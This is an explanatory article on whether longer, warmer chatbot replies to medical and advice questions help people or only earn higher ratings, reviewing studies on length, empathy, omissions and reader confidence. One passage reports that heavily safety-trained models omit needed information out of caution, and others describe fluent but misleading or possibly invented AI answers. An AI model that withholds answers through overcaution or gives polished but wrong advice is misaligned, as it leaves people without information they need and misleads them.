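# Are longer, warmer AI answers more helpful, or only rated higher?

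## What would make an answer helpful and not just well rated?

People now ask AI chatbots about their health, legal position and money. To find out how good the replies are, researchers often ask people to rate them, sometimes alongside a reply from a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The AI replies often score higher. They also tend to be longer and warmer than the human ones, with more wording that expresses care, understanding or reassurance. Length and warmth may make the advice more useful, or they may only raise its rating. A rating is someone's judgment of an answer, usually made straight after reading it, while an outcome is what later happens to the person who received the advice, such as the decision they make, their symptoms, the money they keep or lose, or the result of their legal case.

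A user of AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers, asked about the risk of dying from a swallowed toothpick. The physician's reply was 58 words long, according to The Banner's *Will the toothpick I swallowed kill me?* The physician wrote that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, where it is hard to retrieve, and that many people swallow such things without trouble. The physician advised going to an emergency room and mentioning the toothpick if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT's 191-word reply called the worry natural, explained that wood is not poisonous and that a dull, cooked toothpick only 2 cm long was unlikely to puncture anything, listed symptoms that call for medical help, and ended with advice to try not to worry. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak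 and colleagues, 2023), three health professionals judged the two replies without knowing who wrote them. All three preferred the chatbot's. On five-point scales, they gave it 4.67 for the quality of its information, compared with 3.33 for the physician's reply, and 4.33 for empathy, compared with 2.00.

The three readers may well have been right, since the longer reply does contain more. But its claim that a person without symptoms could safely assume the toothpick had passed is doubtful. In the 136 published cases that *Toothpick ingestion complicated by cecal perforation* tabulates, symptoms began after seven days on average, and 9.6% of the patients died. The questioner's own risk was probably far lower, because doctors tend to publish the bad cases and because an ordinary toothpick is about 6 cm long with sharpened ends, according to *Ingested toothpick retrieved through a lumbar approach*.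 Even so, feeling fine on the first day is weak evidence of safety. The scores record only what the three readers thought of the two replies. Nobody followed up with the questioner, and as Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* pointed out, the study did not test whether AI replies improve anyone's health.

### From style to result

The most obvious way a longer answer can help is by leaving out less of what the person needs to know. But thoroughness, meaning how many of the important facts and steps an answer contains, is different from word count. Another pair of replies that Ayers and colleagues printed shows the difference. A runner had hit their head on a metal bar, had a lump, a headache and a sore neck, and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs in about 40 words. ChatGPT also listed eight, but used about 260 words.

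The two lists only partly overlap. Only ChatGPT's included seizures, slurred speech, changes in behavior and clear fluid from the nose or ears, while only the physician's included vision problems and limb weakness. The NHS's *Head injury and concussion*, the British health service's advice to the public, includes all of these, as well as the question of whether the person takes blood-thinning medicine, which neither reply raised. ChatGPT did add that symptoms can take days to appear, and it recommended an examination in any case. Its reply, six times as long as the physician's, therefore contained some useful extra facts but still missed one that could matter a great deal to some readers. The three professionals scored the physician's information slightly higher, 4.67 against 4.33, but all of them preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33.

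Kind words add no medical facts, so warmth has to help in another way. *Doctor competencies, patient expectations and healthcare context* restates a model from research on doctors and patients, in which talk seldom changes health directly and more often does so through steps in between, such as trust and adherence (whether a person does what the adviser recommended). Patients in the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review of Patients' Experiences in Communicating with Primary Care Physicians* described such steps, linking good communication with more motivation to stick to treatment, telling the doctor important things about their health, and relief from stress. These are the patients' own accounts, which do not establish that their health improved.

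Disclosure, adherence and calm help in different ways. Disclosure improves the advice, since an adviser who learns that someone takes a blood thinner can take that into account. It requires a conversation, so it can't improve a single forum reply, but it could improve the advice of a chatbot that people talk to for half an hour. Better adherence means more people follow the same advice. Calm may be worth having even if people don't act on the advice.

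Length and warmth can also raise a rating without making the answer more helpful. Readers may treat either one as a sign of quality instead of checking the quality itself. Harvard Health suggested, when discussing the empathy scores, that a detailed answer can seem patient or concerned simply because it is longer.

Experiments show readers using length this way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be right. Some saw the bare answer with a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all. Others saw a short explanation, or a long one of roughly 60 to 115 words. People were more confident with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a person would put more confidence in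 the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two was not reliable. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the finding is about how people judge answers.

*Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?* (1999) tested the effect of warmth from a human doctor. It randomly assigned 210 women, 123 of them breast cancer survivors, to watch a video of a physician with or without a short compassionate passage. Women who saw the passage were less anxious afterwards. They also rated the doctor higher on qualities other than kindness, such as encouraging patients' questions and involvement in decisions. Treatment choices did not differ between the groups, and both remembered rather little of the information.

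Cues do not always work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explaining an AI system's verdict, or its uncertainty, did not make people more confident in their decisions. Their confidence was 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for people who received no explanation. The kind of explanation evidently matters, and a longer answer does not necessarily win readers over.

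### Why the rating cannot separate the routes

A rating combines all of a reader's reactions into one number. A reader might give the second toothpick reply an extra point because it included a fact the first reply lacked, because it brought relief, or because it seemed to show care and effort, and the rating would be the same in each case.

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows how completely this can hide a difference. In it, 308 US adults saw hard factual questions with answers from a made-up AI system called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and some came with an explanation. Participants then gave their own answer and rated how well Theta had justified its reply, from 1 to 7. The figures below are for replies without links to sources.

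| | Theta right, answer only | Theta right, with explanation | Theta wrong, answer only | Theta wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Participants who answered correctly | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |

People rated explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings alone could not distinguish the two. Yet people were right more often after getting an explanation of a right answer, and wrong more often after getting an explanation of a wrong one.

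Rating inflation is the part of a rating increase that a better outcome doesn't explain. When Theta was wrong, the explanation raised the rating by 2.70 points while correct answers became less common, so if the outcome is getting the question right, all 2.70 points were inflation. When Theta was right, the explanation raised the rating by 2.94 points and did help. It is harder to say how much of that increase came from the help, because rating points and correct answers are different units. But the explanation added 2.70 points even when it helped nobody, which suggests that most of the 2.94 would have been there without the help. So an answer can be better than its rival and still have an inflated rating. An inflated rating doesn't mean the rater was careless, since they may be accurately reporting how the answer struck them.

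These were trivia-like questions, picked because most people get them wrong, but something similar happens in ordinary medical care. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006) compared 236 vulnerable older patients' ratings of their care with a review of the care itself. Ratings were higher where patients reported better communication, but had no significant association with technical quality. RAND (2006) reported that the patients rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average and had received 55% of the care that experts recommend. However, *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) found that hospitals with better ratings also performed better on technical measures, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.63 across 927 hospitals. So ratings can indicate quality, at least when averaged over a whole hospital's patients, but they are much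 weaker evidence of why one particular answer beat another.

### When more adherence is a gain

A warm reply may persuade more people to act on advice, but whether that helps them depends on how good the advice is.

Suppose a share q of the advice is right. Compared with ignoring it, following right advice gains a person b, and following wrong advice costs them h. Each extra person who follows the advice because of its tone then gains on average

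qb − (1 − q)h.

As an invented example, let b = 1 and h = 3, so a wrong step does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If 90% of the advice is right, each extra follower gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At 75% the gain is zero. At 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the kind tone now does harm, although most of the advice is still right and the tone persuades people as well as before.

Advice breaks even when its chance of being right, q, equals h/(b + h), where b is the benefit of right advice and h is the harm of wrong advice. Medicine has used the same reasoning, called the threshold model, for decades. A physician who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat only if its probability is above a threshold. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that treating and not treating are equally attractive at that threshold. *The threshold model revisited* gives the expected value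 of treating as pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ and of not treating as pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄, where p is the probability of disease and the U's are the values of the four possible results. Setting these equal gives a threshold of h/(b + h) again, where b is now the benefit of treating a sick patient (U₁ − U₃) and h is the harm of treating a healthy one (U₄ − U₂). If wrong advice does as much harm as right advice does good, it needs to be right more than half the time. If it does nine times as much harm, it needs to be right more than 90% of the time.

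The formula assumes that tone leads as many extra people to follow wrong advice as right advice, but readers might be more discerning. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 70% of the extra agreement went to right ones, so q would be 0.7 rather than 0.5. At b = 1 and h = 3, the result would still be a small loss. Kim and colleagues did not report the difference between the two increases as statistically significant, so the figures illustrate how discernment would change the calculation but are weak evidence that readers have it.

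Drug trials offer a real-world counterpart. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) pooled 21 studies with 46,847 participants. Among people on beneficial drugs, the odds of dying were 0.55 times as high for those who took them as prescribed as for those who did not. For two drug treatments that turned out to be harmful, the ratio was 2.90, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on 53 deaths (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 8.11). The beneficial drugs may not explain all of the first difference, because people who faithfully took a placebo also died less, with a ratio of 0.56, and the placebo itself is unlikely to have caused that. People who take their tablets as prescribed probably look after themselves in other ways, and a study that merely compares those who follow AI advice with those who ignore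 it would have the same problem.

### Comfort

A frightened person who feels better after a kind reply has benefited, even if the advice was poor. Relief from anxiety is an outcome, so a rating that rises because readers are calmer reflects a better outcome. It would be odd to call that rating inflated, and the definition does not require it. But the relief is not evidence that the advice was good.

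Patients' ratings of a treatment can differ widely from its measured effect, as an asthma trial described in *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* shows. Forty-six patients each received a real inhaler, a dummy inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment at different times. They reported 50% relief with the real inhaler, 45% with the dummy, 46% with sham acupuncture and 21% with no treatment. The amount of air they could force from their lungs increased by 20.1% with the real inhaler and by about 7.5% with each of the other three. The relief from the dummy inhaler was worth having, but a doctor who asked only about relief would have thought the dummy nearly as good as the real one.

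Comfort should therefore be measured separately, for instance with a standard anxiety questionnaire, which may show no benefit. In *Preconsultation compassion video to reduce anxiety among patients*, Winn, Grana and colleagues (2024) emailed cancer patients either a compassionate video or a plain introductory one before their first appointment. Median anxiety on arrival was 7 in both groups. Only a quarter of the patients reported watching the video, and few of the 2,043 completed the questionnaire, so the trial is better evidence about emailed videos than about compassion. Still, it shows that the calming effect in the 1999 experiment may not carry over to patients awaiting a real consultation.

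Comfort, once measured, can be added to the same sum. If a warm tone is worth c to every reader and leads a further share e of them to follow the advice, the average reader gains c + e(qb − (1 − q)h). With the invented figures from before, q = 0.7 and e = 0.1, the second term is −0.02, so any comfort worth more than 0.02 would leave readers better off on average despite the poor advice. That is plausible for a minor worry but less so for the toothpick case, where the line most likely to soothe might also lead a person to stop watching for trouble. Any resulting delay would count toward h, however calm the person had felt in the meantime.

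## How much of the higher ratings do length and warmth explain?

Length explains part of the higher ratings that AI advice receives, but chatbots have also been rated higher than humans when their replies were about the same length. The share that warmth explains is harder to estimate, because the warmer replies usually also contain more information.

The swallowed toothpick was one of 195 questions that Ayers and colleagues drew at random from AskDocs posts of October 2022. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and removed any phrases that revealed it was an AI. Three health professionals compared each ChatGPT reply with a physician's, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' replies. ChatGPT's replies averaged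 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

The study tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but it set the pattern for later comparisons and gives a first idea of how much length matters. The professionals liked the physicians' replies better when they were longer. The chatbot won 71.4% of evaluations against physician replies longer than the median, and 62.0% against the longest quarter (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). A tie would be 50%, so the chatbot's lead over the longest quarter was less than half its overall lead. The lead might have shrunk further against physician replies as long as the chatbot's, but there were few of those. The longest quarter began at about 62 words and averaged no more than about 175, judging from the published figures. Physicians who wrote more had probably also thought harder about the question, and that extra care may explain some of the change.

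Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluators, who were also coauthors of the paper, could have mistaken length for empathy. The evaluators did not check the replies separately for errors, and the study did not measure patient outcomes.

### Replies of similar length

In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the difference in length. They gave three chatbots 200 cancer questions from AskDocs and told them to keep each answer to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Six cancer specialists rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each.

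| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

Claude exceeded the limit, but GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's replies were not significantly longer than the physicians', and the specialists still rated both models' replies higher. The leads were smaller than in the study by Ayers and colleagues, though. GPT-3.5 led by 0.25 points for quality and 0.74 for empathy, compared with 0.87 and 1.50 in that study. The two studies used different questions, raters and empathy scales, so this is only weak evidence that length produced much of the earlier lead.

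Chen and colleagues matched only the average length of the replies, though they describe their comparison as controlling for length. Judging by the confidence intervals, the physicians' replies varied in length more than five times as much as GPT-3.5's. A 30-word reply and a 220-word reply average 125 words, the same as two 125-word replies. If raters mark down the very short reply heavily and give the very long one little extra credit, the physicians' average rating will be lower even though the average word counts match.

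Claude's replies were 58 words longer than GPT-4's and scored 0.34 points higher for empathy, but only 0.04 higher for quality. These specialists, at least, did not seem to rate a reply's quality much higher just because it was longer and felt kinder.

A more direct test is to have the same chatbot answer at two lengths. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a 2024 study by Soroudi that did this with questions for plastic surgeons and their clinical colleagues. Medical students found ChatGPT's full replies significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians' (p = 0.125). This fits the idea that length makes a reply seem caring. However, the brief replies may have had a small advantage that the study could not detect, and shortening a reply can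 also remove kind sentences.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) compared replies from hospital staff and GPT-4 to 19 complaints sent to a Singapore hospital. The 188 participants, more than half of them health care workers, saw the staff and GPT-4 replies side by side and rated them on ten-point scales. The staff replies averaged 76 words and GPT-4's averaged 238. GPT-4's median score was 8 for appropriateness, empathy, quality and satisfaction, while the staff's was 4 for empathy and 5 for the rest.

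Across all the replies, each additional word went with a score 0.015 to 0.019 points higher. But when Yong and colleagues analysed the staff's and ChatGPT's replies separately, word count predicted scores only for the staff's replies. ChatGPT's scores were high whatever the length. Participants may have liked something other than length in its replies, or the replies may all have been long enough already. Yong and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for at most 250 words, or 350 for complex complaints, and its replies averaged 238, so there were probably few short ones for participants to mark down.

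Yong and colleagues also estimated that word count accounted for 0.68 points of ChatGPT's lead in appropriateness, 0.77 in quality and 0.71 in satisfaction, or about a quarter of each three-point gap between the medians. But this calculation assumes that an extra word raises ratings by the same amount whoever wrote it, and the separate analyses suggest otherwise. One staff reply of 195 words scored higher than the other staff replies but lower than six ChatGPT replies of similar length, at least five of which answered different complaints. This is some evidence that ChatGPT had an advantage beyond length, but it rests on a single staff reply.

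### What an adjustment for length removes

A reply may be longer because it contains more of what the person needs. So if a chatbot's lead in the ratings disappears after a statistical adjustment for length, that doesn't prove people were merely rewarding verbosity.

In an invented example, ratings rise by 0.5 points for every 50 words. A physician writes 50 words containing one fact the patient needs. Two AI replies are each 200 words long, but one gives four such facts and the other gives only the physician's fact.

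| | Physician | AI with more facts | AI with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Needed facts | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rating | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rating adjusted to 50 words | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both AI replies are 150 words longer than the physician's, so the adjustment subtracts 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 points from each, leaving all three replies tied. This is correct for the padded reply, because the patient learned nothing from the extra words. But the other AI reply included three facts that the physician omitted, and the adjustment removes all the credit for them. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from word counts and ratings alone. They have to count the needed facts in each reply or find out what happened to the people who read the replies.

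Adjusting for length can also remove too little of a chatbot's lead in ratings. A chatbot that still leads at equal length may be giving better information, but it may also have a kinder tone or a tidier layout, neither of which depends on length. So the real benefit could be larger or smaller than the lead that remains after the adjustment.

The same ambiguity affects professional raters. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis*, experts scored how closely chatbots' answers matched an earlier publication on the disease, and longer answers tended to score higher. The experts may have been swayed by length itself, or the longer answers may have covered more of the publication and so matched it more closely. In the second case, adjusting the scores for length would make them less accurate.

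Chatbot leaderboards that rank models by which answers people prefer have the same problem. Some correct for length by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. This gives developers less reason to pad answers. But in the invented case, the correction would treat the reply with four facts and the reply with one as equals.

Chen and colleagues asked specialists to rate completeness, and GPT-4's replies scored 3.53 against 2.89 for the physicians', although they were only 15 words longer on average. This suggests that GPT-4 fitted more useful content into a similar length. But these scores are still ratings, and a fluent, well-organized reply may look more complete than it is.

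Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, came closer to separating content from word count, although that was not their main aim. They collected Reddit posts asking for help with self-discipline, along with the most upvoted replies. In their first study, 161 people in advice-giving jobs, such as teachers, counselors and fitness coaches, ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the top Reddit reply. The researchers did not match the replies for length. On the 25 posts they reused later, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit replies averaged 113.

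In a second study, an AI edited those Reddit replies in two ways. For one version, it looked for gaps and filled them, which raised the average length to 317 words. For the other, it followed the first group's suggestions of one thing to add or change, and the average stayed at 120 words. Another 49 raters compared both versions with two edited versions of GPT-4o's reply. They ranked the 317-word version best overall and the 120-word version last.

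Fixing what raters had said was wrong therefore did less for a reply's ranking than letting an AI add about 200 words. The added words may have contained good advice, but nobody measured how much. When the same raters ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit, the 317-word version dropped to third and an edited GPT-4o reply came first. Raters who preferred the longest reply were apparently less sure it would do the most good. The second ranking was only a prediction, because Kumar and colleagues did not follow anyone who had taken the advice.

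### Warmth and information together

AI answers are rated higher for empathy fairly consistently. Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies, all of ChatGPT, and found a standardized effect size of 0.87 in favor of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which they put at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. A standardized effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores within them; 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

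However, most of the scales were improvised, and only one of the 15 studies in the review used a validated empathy questionnaire. On that questionnaire, which runs from 10 to 50, ChatGPT beat neurologists by 1.38 points, a much less impressive margin. Two studies, both in dermatology, favored the human clinicians.

In many of these studies, the raters were health professionals. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, gave 65 of the question-and-reply sets from Ayers and colleagues to lay raters recruited online without regard to medical training. Each of the 1,454 participants read one reply and imagined being the patient. The lay raters also found the chatbot more empathetic, rating it 3.25 on average, against 2.60 for the physicians (d = 0.56).

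To find out why, Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the replies without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings (d = 0.79) and more reassurance (d = 0.44). But the difference in medical information, which also favored the chatbot, was larger than either (d = 1.28), and the physicians' replies seemed much more hurried (d = 1.82). A participant who preferred the chatbot could have been responding to any of these differences.

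In a regression, Ruben and colleagues found that participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies with more validation, reassurance and similar wording, whoever had written them, while medical detail did not significantly predict those ratings. So warm wording probably explains part of the lead in empathy. The researchers did not run the same analysis for quality or trust, which would have helped show whether warmth also affects how people judge the information. They also did not check whether the information was correct.

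Ratings can change even when the text stays the same. In one experiment, some participants read a chatbot reply labeled as a chatbot's, and others read one labeled as a physician's. The false label raised the average rating for quality from 3.94 to 4.19, and for trust from 3.58 to 3.94. The physician label could also change the outcome by persuading more people to follow the advice.

Patients themselves have given similar ratings. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, they rated ChatGPT above an expert panel for empathy and usefulness. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a later review, reports average empathy ratings from 64 patients of 4.18 for ChatGPT and 2.70 for the panel.

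In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, weight-loss surgery patients rated the length of replies on a scale where 1 meant far too short, 3 ideal and 5 far too long. They gave the physicians' replies 2.4 and the AI's 3.4. They also rated the AI's replies as more complete (4.5 against 3.4) and more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2). The patients evidently wanted longer replies than the physicians wrote, but slightly shorter ones than the AI wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers reward all extra length.

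Patients can also prefer physicians' replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel reviewed replies to messages from people with cancer. For questions about medical decisions, the panel judged 45% of the physicians' replies mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% of the chatbot's. It found the chatbot untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of cases, and the physicians in 7%. For questions that called only for general education, completeness and trust did not differ significantly.

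### High ratings for doubtful answers

Readers often cannot check what they rate. Yong and colleagues printed a complaint about a rude member of the clinic's staff, to which ChatGPT replied that the clinic manager had already counselled her and that the matter would affect her annual review. They describe giving ChatGPT only the complaint and some instructions, which would mean that it made these assurances up. But the reply from hospital staff reported much the same steps, so ChatGPT either had more information than the paper describes or happened to invent similar details. The participants who scored the reply could not tell which.

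Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how much lay people trust medical answers from AI. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy, usually because most of the physicians had replied "maybe" or "no". Then 96 lay participants rated a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source.

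| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 47 | 44 | 40 |
| Participants calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Ease of understanding (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy answers scored at least as well as the doctors' on every measure in the table, though only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Length cannot be the reason, because the AI answers were, if anything, shorter. Warmth is also an unlikely explanation, because an automated measure of positive and negative wording did not differ significantly between the groups, though such a measure is a crude guide to warmth. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, and readers may also take clear writing as a sign of quality. Clear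 writing is useful in itself if the content is sound.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied in 16 words that the surgery might improve it but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3's answer is easier to read, but it leaves the patient with false hope about the surgery.

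The label "low accuracy" may be too harsh for some of the AI's answers. The physicians who assigned it seem to have known that they were judging an AI. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants' trust in some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable.

Shekar and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to follow the advice. The averages were 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, with no significant differences. Participants were imagining themselves as the patient, so their responses may not reliably predict what they would do with advice about their own health.

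## Do longer answers leave readers better informed?

Most of the serious errors researchers have counted in AI medical advice are omissions of something the person needed to know, which is a good reason for longer answers. But many of the extra words in AI answers add no needed facts, and patients forget much of what doctors tell them.

### What AI medical advice leaves out

The most detailed evidence comes from NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and have since updated with models from 2026. Its 100 core cases are based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers gave the cases to 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors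 were omissions.

Wu and colleagues judged the answers against a list of 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 by weighing its expected benefit against its expected harm. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, for example, an answer should include a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice on when to seek further care, and it should not include opioids. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An AI grader compared each answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

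The 80% figure partly reflects how the benchmark works. An answer that recommended nothing could only make errors of omission, and it would risk severe harm in 37% of the cases. The grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without a reminder. A patient would be less able to supply what was missing, but NOHARM does not test what patients do with the answers.

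*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of omissions in six models, supports the same conclusion. Every model scored higher for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for harm by commission (0.61 at most). On the preregistered test, the omission finding was statistically significant for five models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Opus and GPT-5.2, which the researchers had ranked as the most heavily safety-trained, scored only 0.16 and 0.09 for commission but 0.79 and 1.13 for omission, so caution may be one reason models leave things out. If so, longer answers will not necessarily help, since a cautious model can write at length about seeing a doctor without answering the question. Opus also did the scoring, which is a reason to be wary of its relatively good result.

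### Whether longer answers omit less

Longer answers probably omit less, up to a point, but it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of trying to be complete. Wu and colleagues ran NOHARM both without special instructions and with a prompt that asked for complete recommendations in either 200 or 500 words. The prompt improved the scores of the general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools already had careful instructions. Models can evidently omit less when asked, but the request for completeness may have mattered more than the word limit.

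Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing answers that were longer than the experts' longest reference answer, and the models' ranking hardly changed. But they ran this check on answers to the 200-word prompt, and those answers may have had little excess length to penalize.

*MDIA* (2026) reports scores by answer length for a medical system made up of several AI agents. The developers tested it on 525 tasks from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that checks answers against lists of what they should contain and deducts points for length. Answers under 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out needed facts. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000, the deduction for length outweighed the gain in content. The short and long answers may have been for different kinds of questions,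 so length may not explain the whole difference.

The developers then told the system to cut introductions and filler but never doses, time limits, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. Some of the improvement may come from a smaller deduction, but the system seems to have cut more than a third of the text without losing much content.

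AI graders may favor length much as people do, so their scores should be treated with some caution. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges scored medical answers against a rubric. An answer twice as long as another to the same question scored 0.59 points higher, or 1.23 points higher in six-turn conversations. As with human experts, the longer answers may have scored higher because they covered more or because the judges favored length. NOHARM is less exposed to this problem because its grader gives credit for specific actions.

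Detail also doesn't help if the main recommendation is wrong. In one NOHARM case, a woman with melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with three specific drugs beforehand, a slower infusion of 90 to 120 minutes and checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, although it looks at least as thorough.

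### Added words and added facts

Suppose someone has bumped their head and asks a chatbot what to do. The table shows an invented short answer and two ways of making it longer.

| Version | Answer | Words | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A headache and a lump are common after a knock to the head. Rest today, and go to an emergency department if you vomit, feel confused or become very drowsy. | 30 | 3 |
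| Padded | I'm sorry to hear about your knock to the head, and it's natural to be worried about it. A headache and a lump are common after this kind of knock, and many people notice them. Rest today and take things easy. If you vomit, feel confused or become very drowsy, it is important to take this seriously and go to an emergency department. | 63 | 3 |
| Completed | A headache and a lump are common after a knock to the head. Rest today, and go to an emergency department if you vomit, feel confused, become very drowsy or notice clear fluid coming from your nose or ears. | 39 | 4 |

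The padded answer is twice as long as the short one but gives the reader nothing new to act on. The completed answer adds a warning sign from the NHS's list in only nine more words, though it still omits others, such as seizures. A person whose only symptom was clear fluid from the nose could read the padded answer carefully and stay at home.

The findings on omissions support the completed answer. A grader like NOHARM's would give credit for the extra warning sign if the experts had listed it, but none for the sympathy. The shortened answers in *MDIA* suggest that a system can drop wording like that in the padded version and keep the facts.

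Padding can even hide important information. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, Qwen3-Next-80B failed on conversational quality in nearly a third of its conversations, mainly because stock phrases of encouragement buried critical medical guidance. The strongest models largely avoided this, and none of GPT-5.5's conversations scored below "good". The weakest models also gave short, generic answers to complex questions and long answers to simple ones.

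Longer answers may sometimes win comparisons because they carry more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of comparisons judged by AI, which concluded that this is the main reason they win. But that analysis measured information by how unpredictable the text was, and irrelevant text can be as unpredictable as useful text.

Researchers have tested this with human readers by shortening consent forms for medical research and checking what people understood. Christine Grady and colleagues cut one form by almost 70%, to 1,821 words, and found no significant difference in understanding, according to Medical Xpress' *Concise consent forms are effectively understood by clinical trial participants* (2017). Krishnamurti and Argo let potential participants decide which information mattered most and built a form around it. The form was 86% shorter, and Carnegie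 Mellon University reports that patients understood it as well as the longer one.

A newer trial gave 334 people one of three consent forms about a stroke-prevention drug, and the shorter forms improved comprehension, according to BlackDoctor's *Shorter Clinical Trial Consent Forms Improve Participant Comprehension*. The title of the trial's paper, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), indicates that the researchers also redesigned the forms, so length may not explain all of the improvement. The longest form was 21 pages, so the result may not apply to a 300-word chatbot answer.

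### Confidence without better judgment

Longer answers can also mislead. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers. For 179 of them, the answers varied in length and in stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The other 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations.

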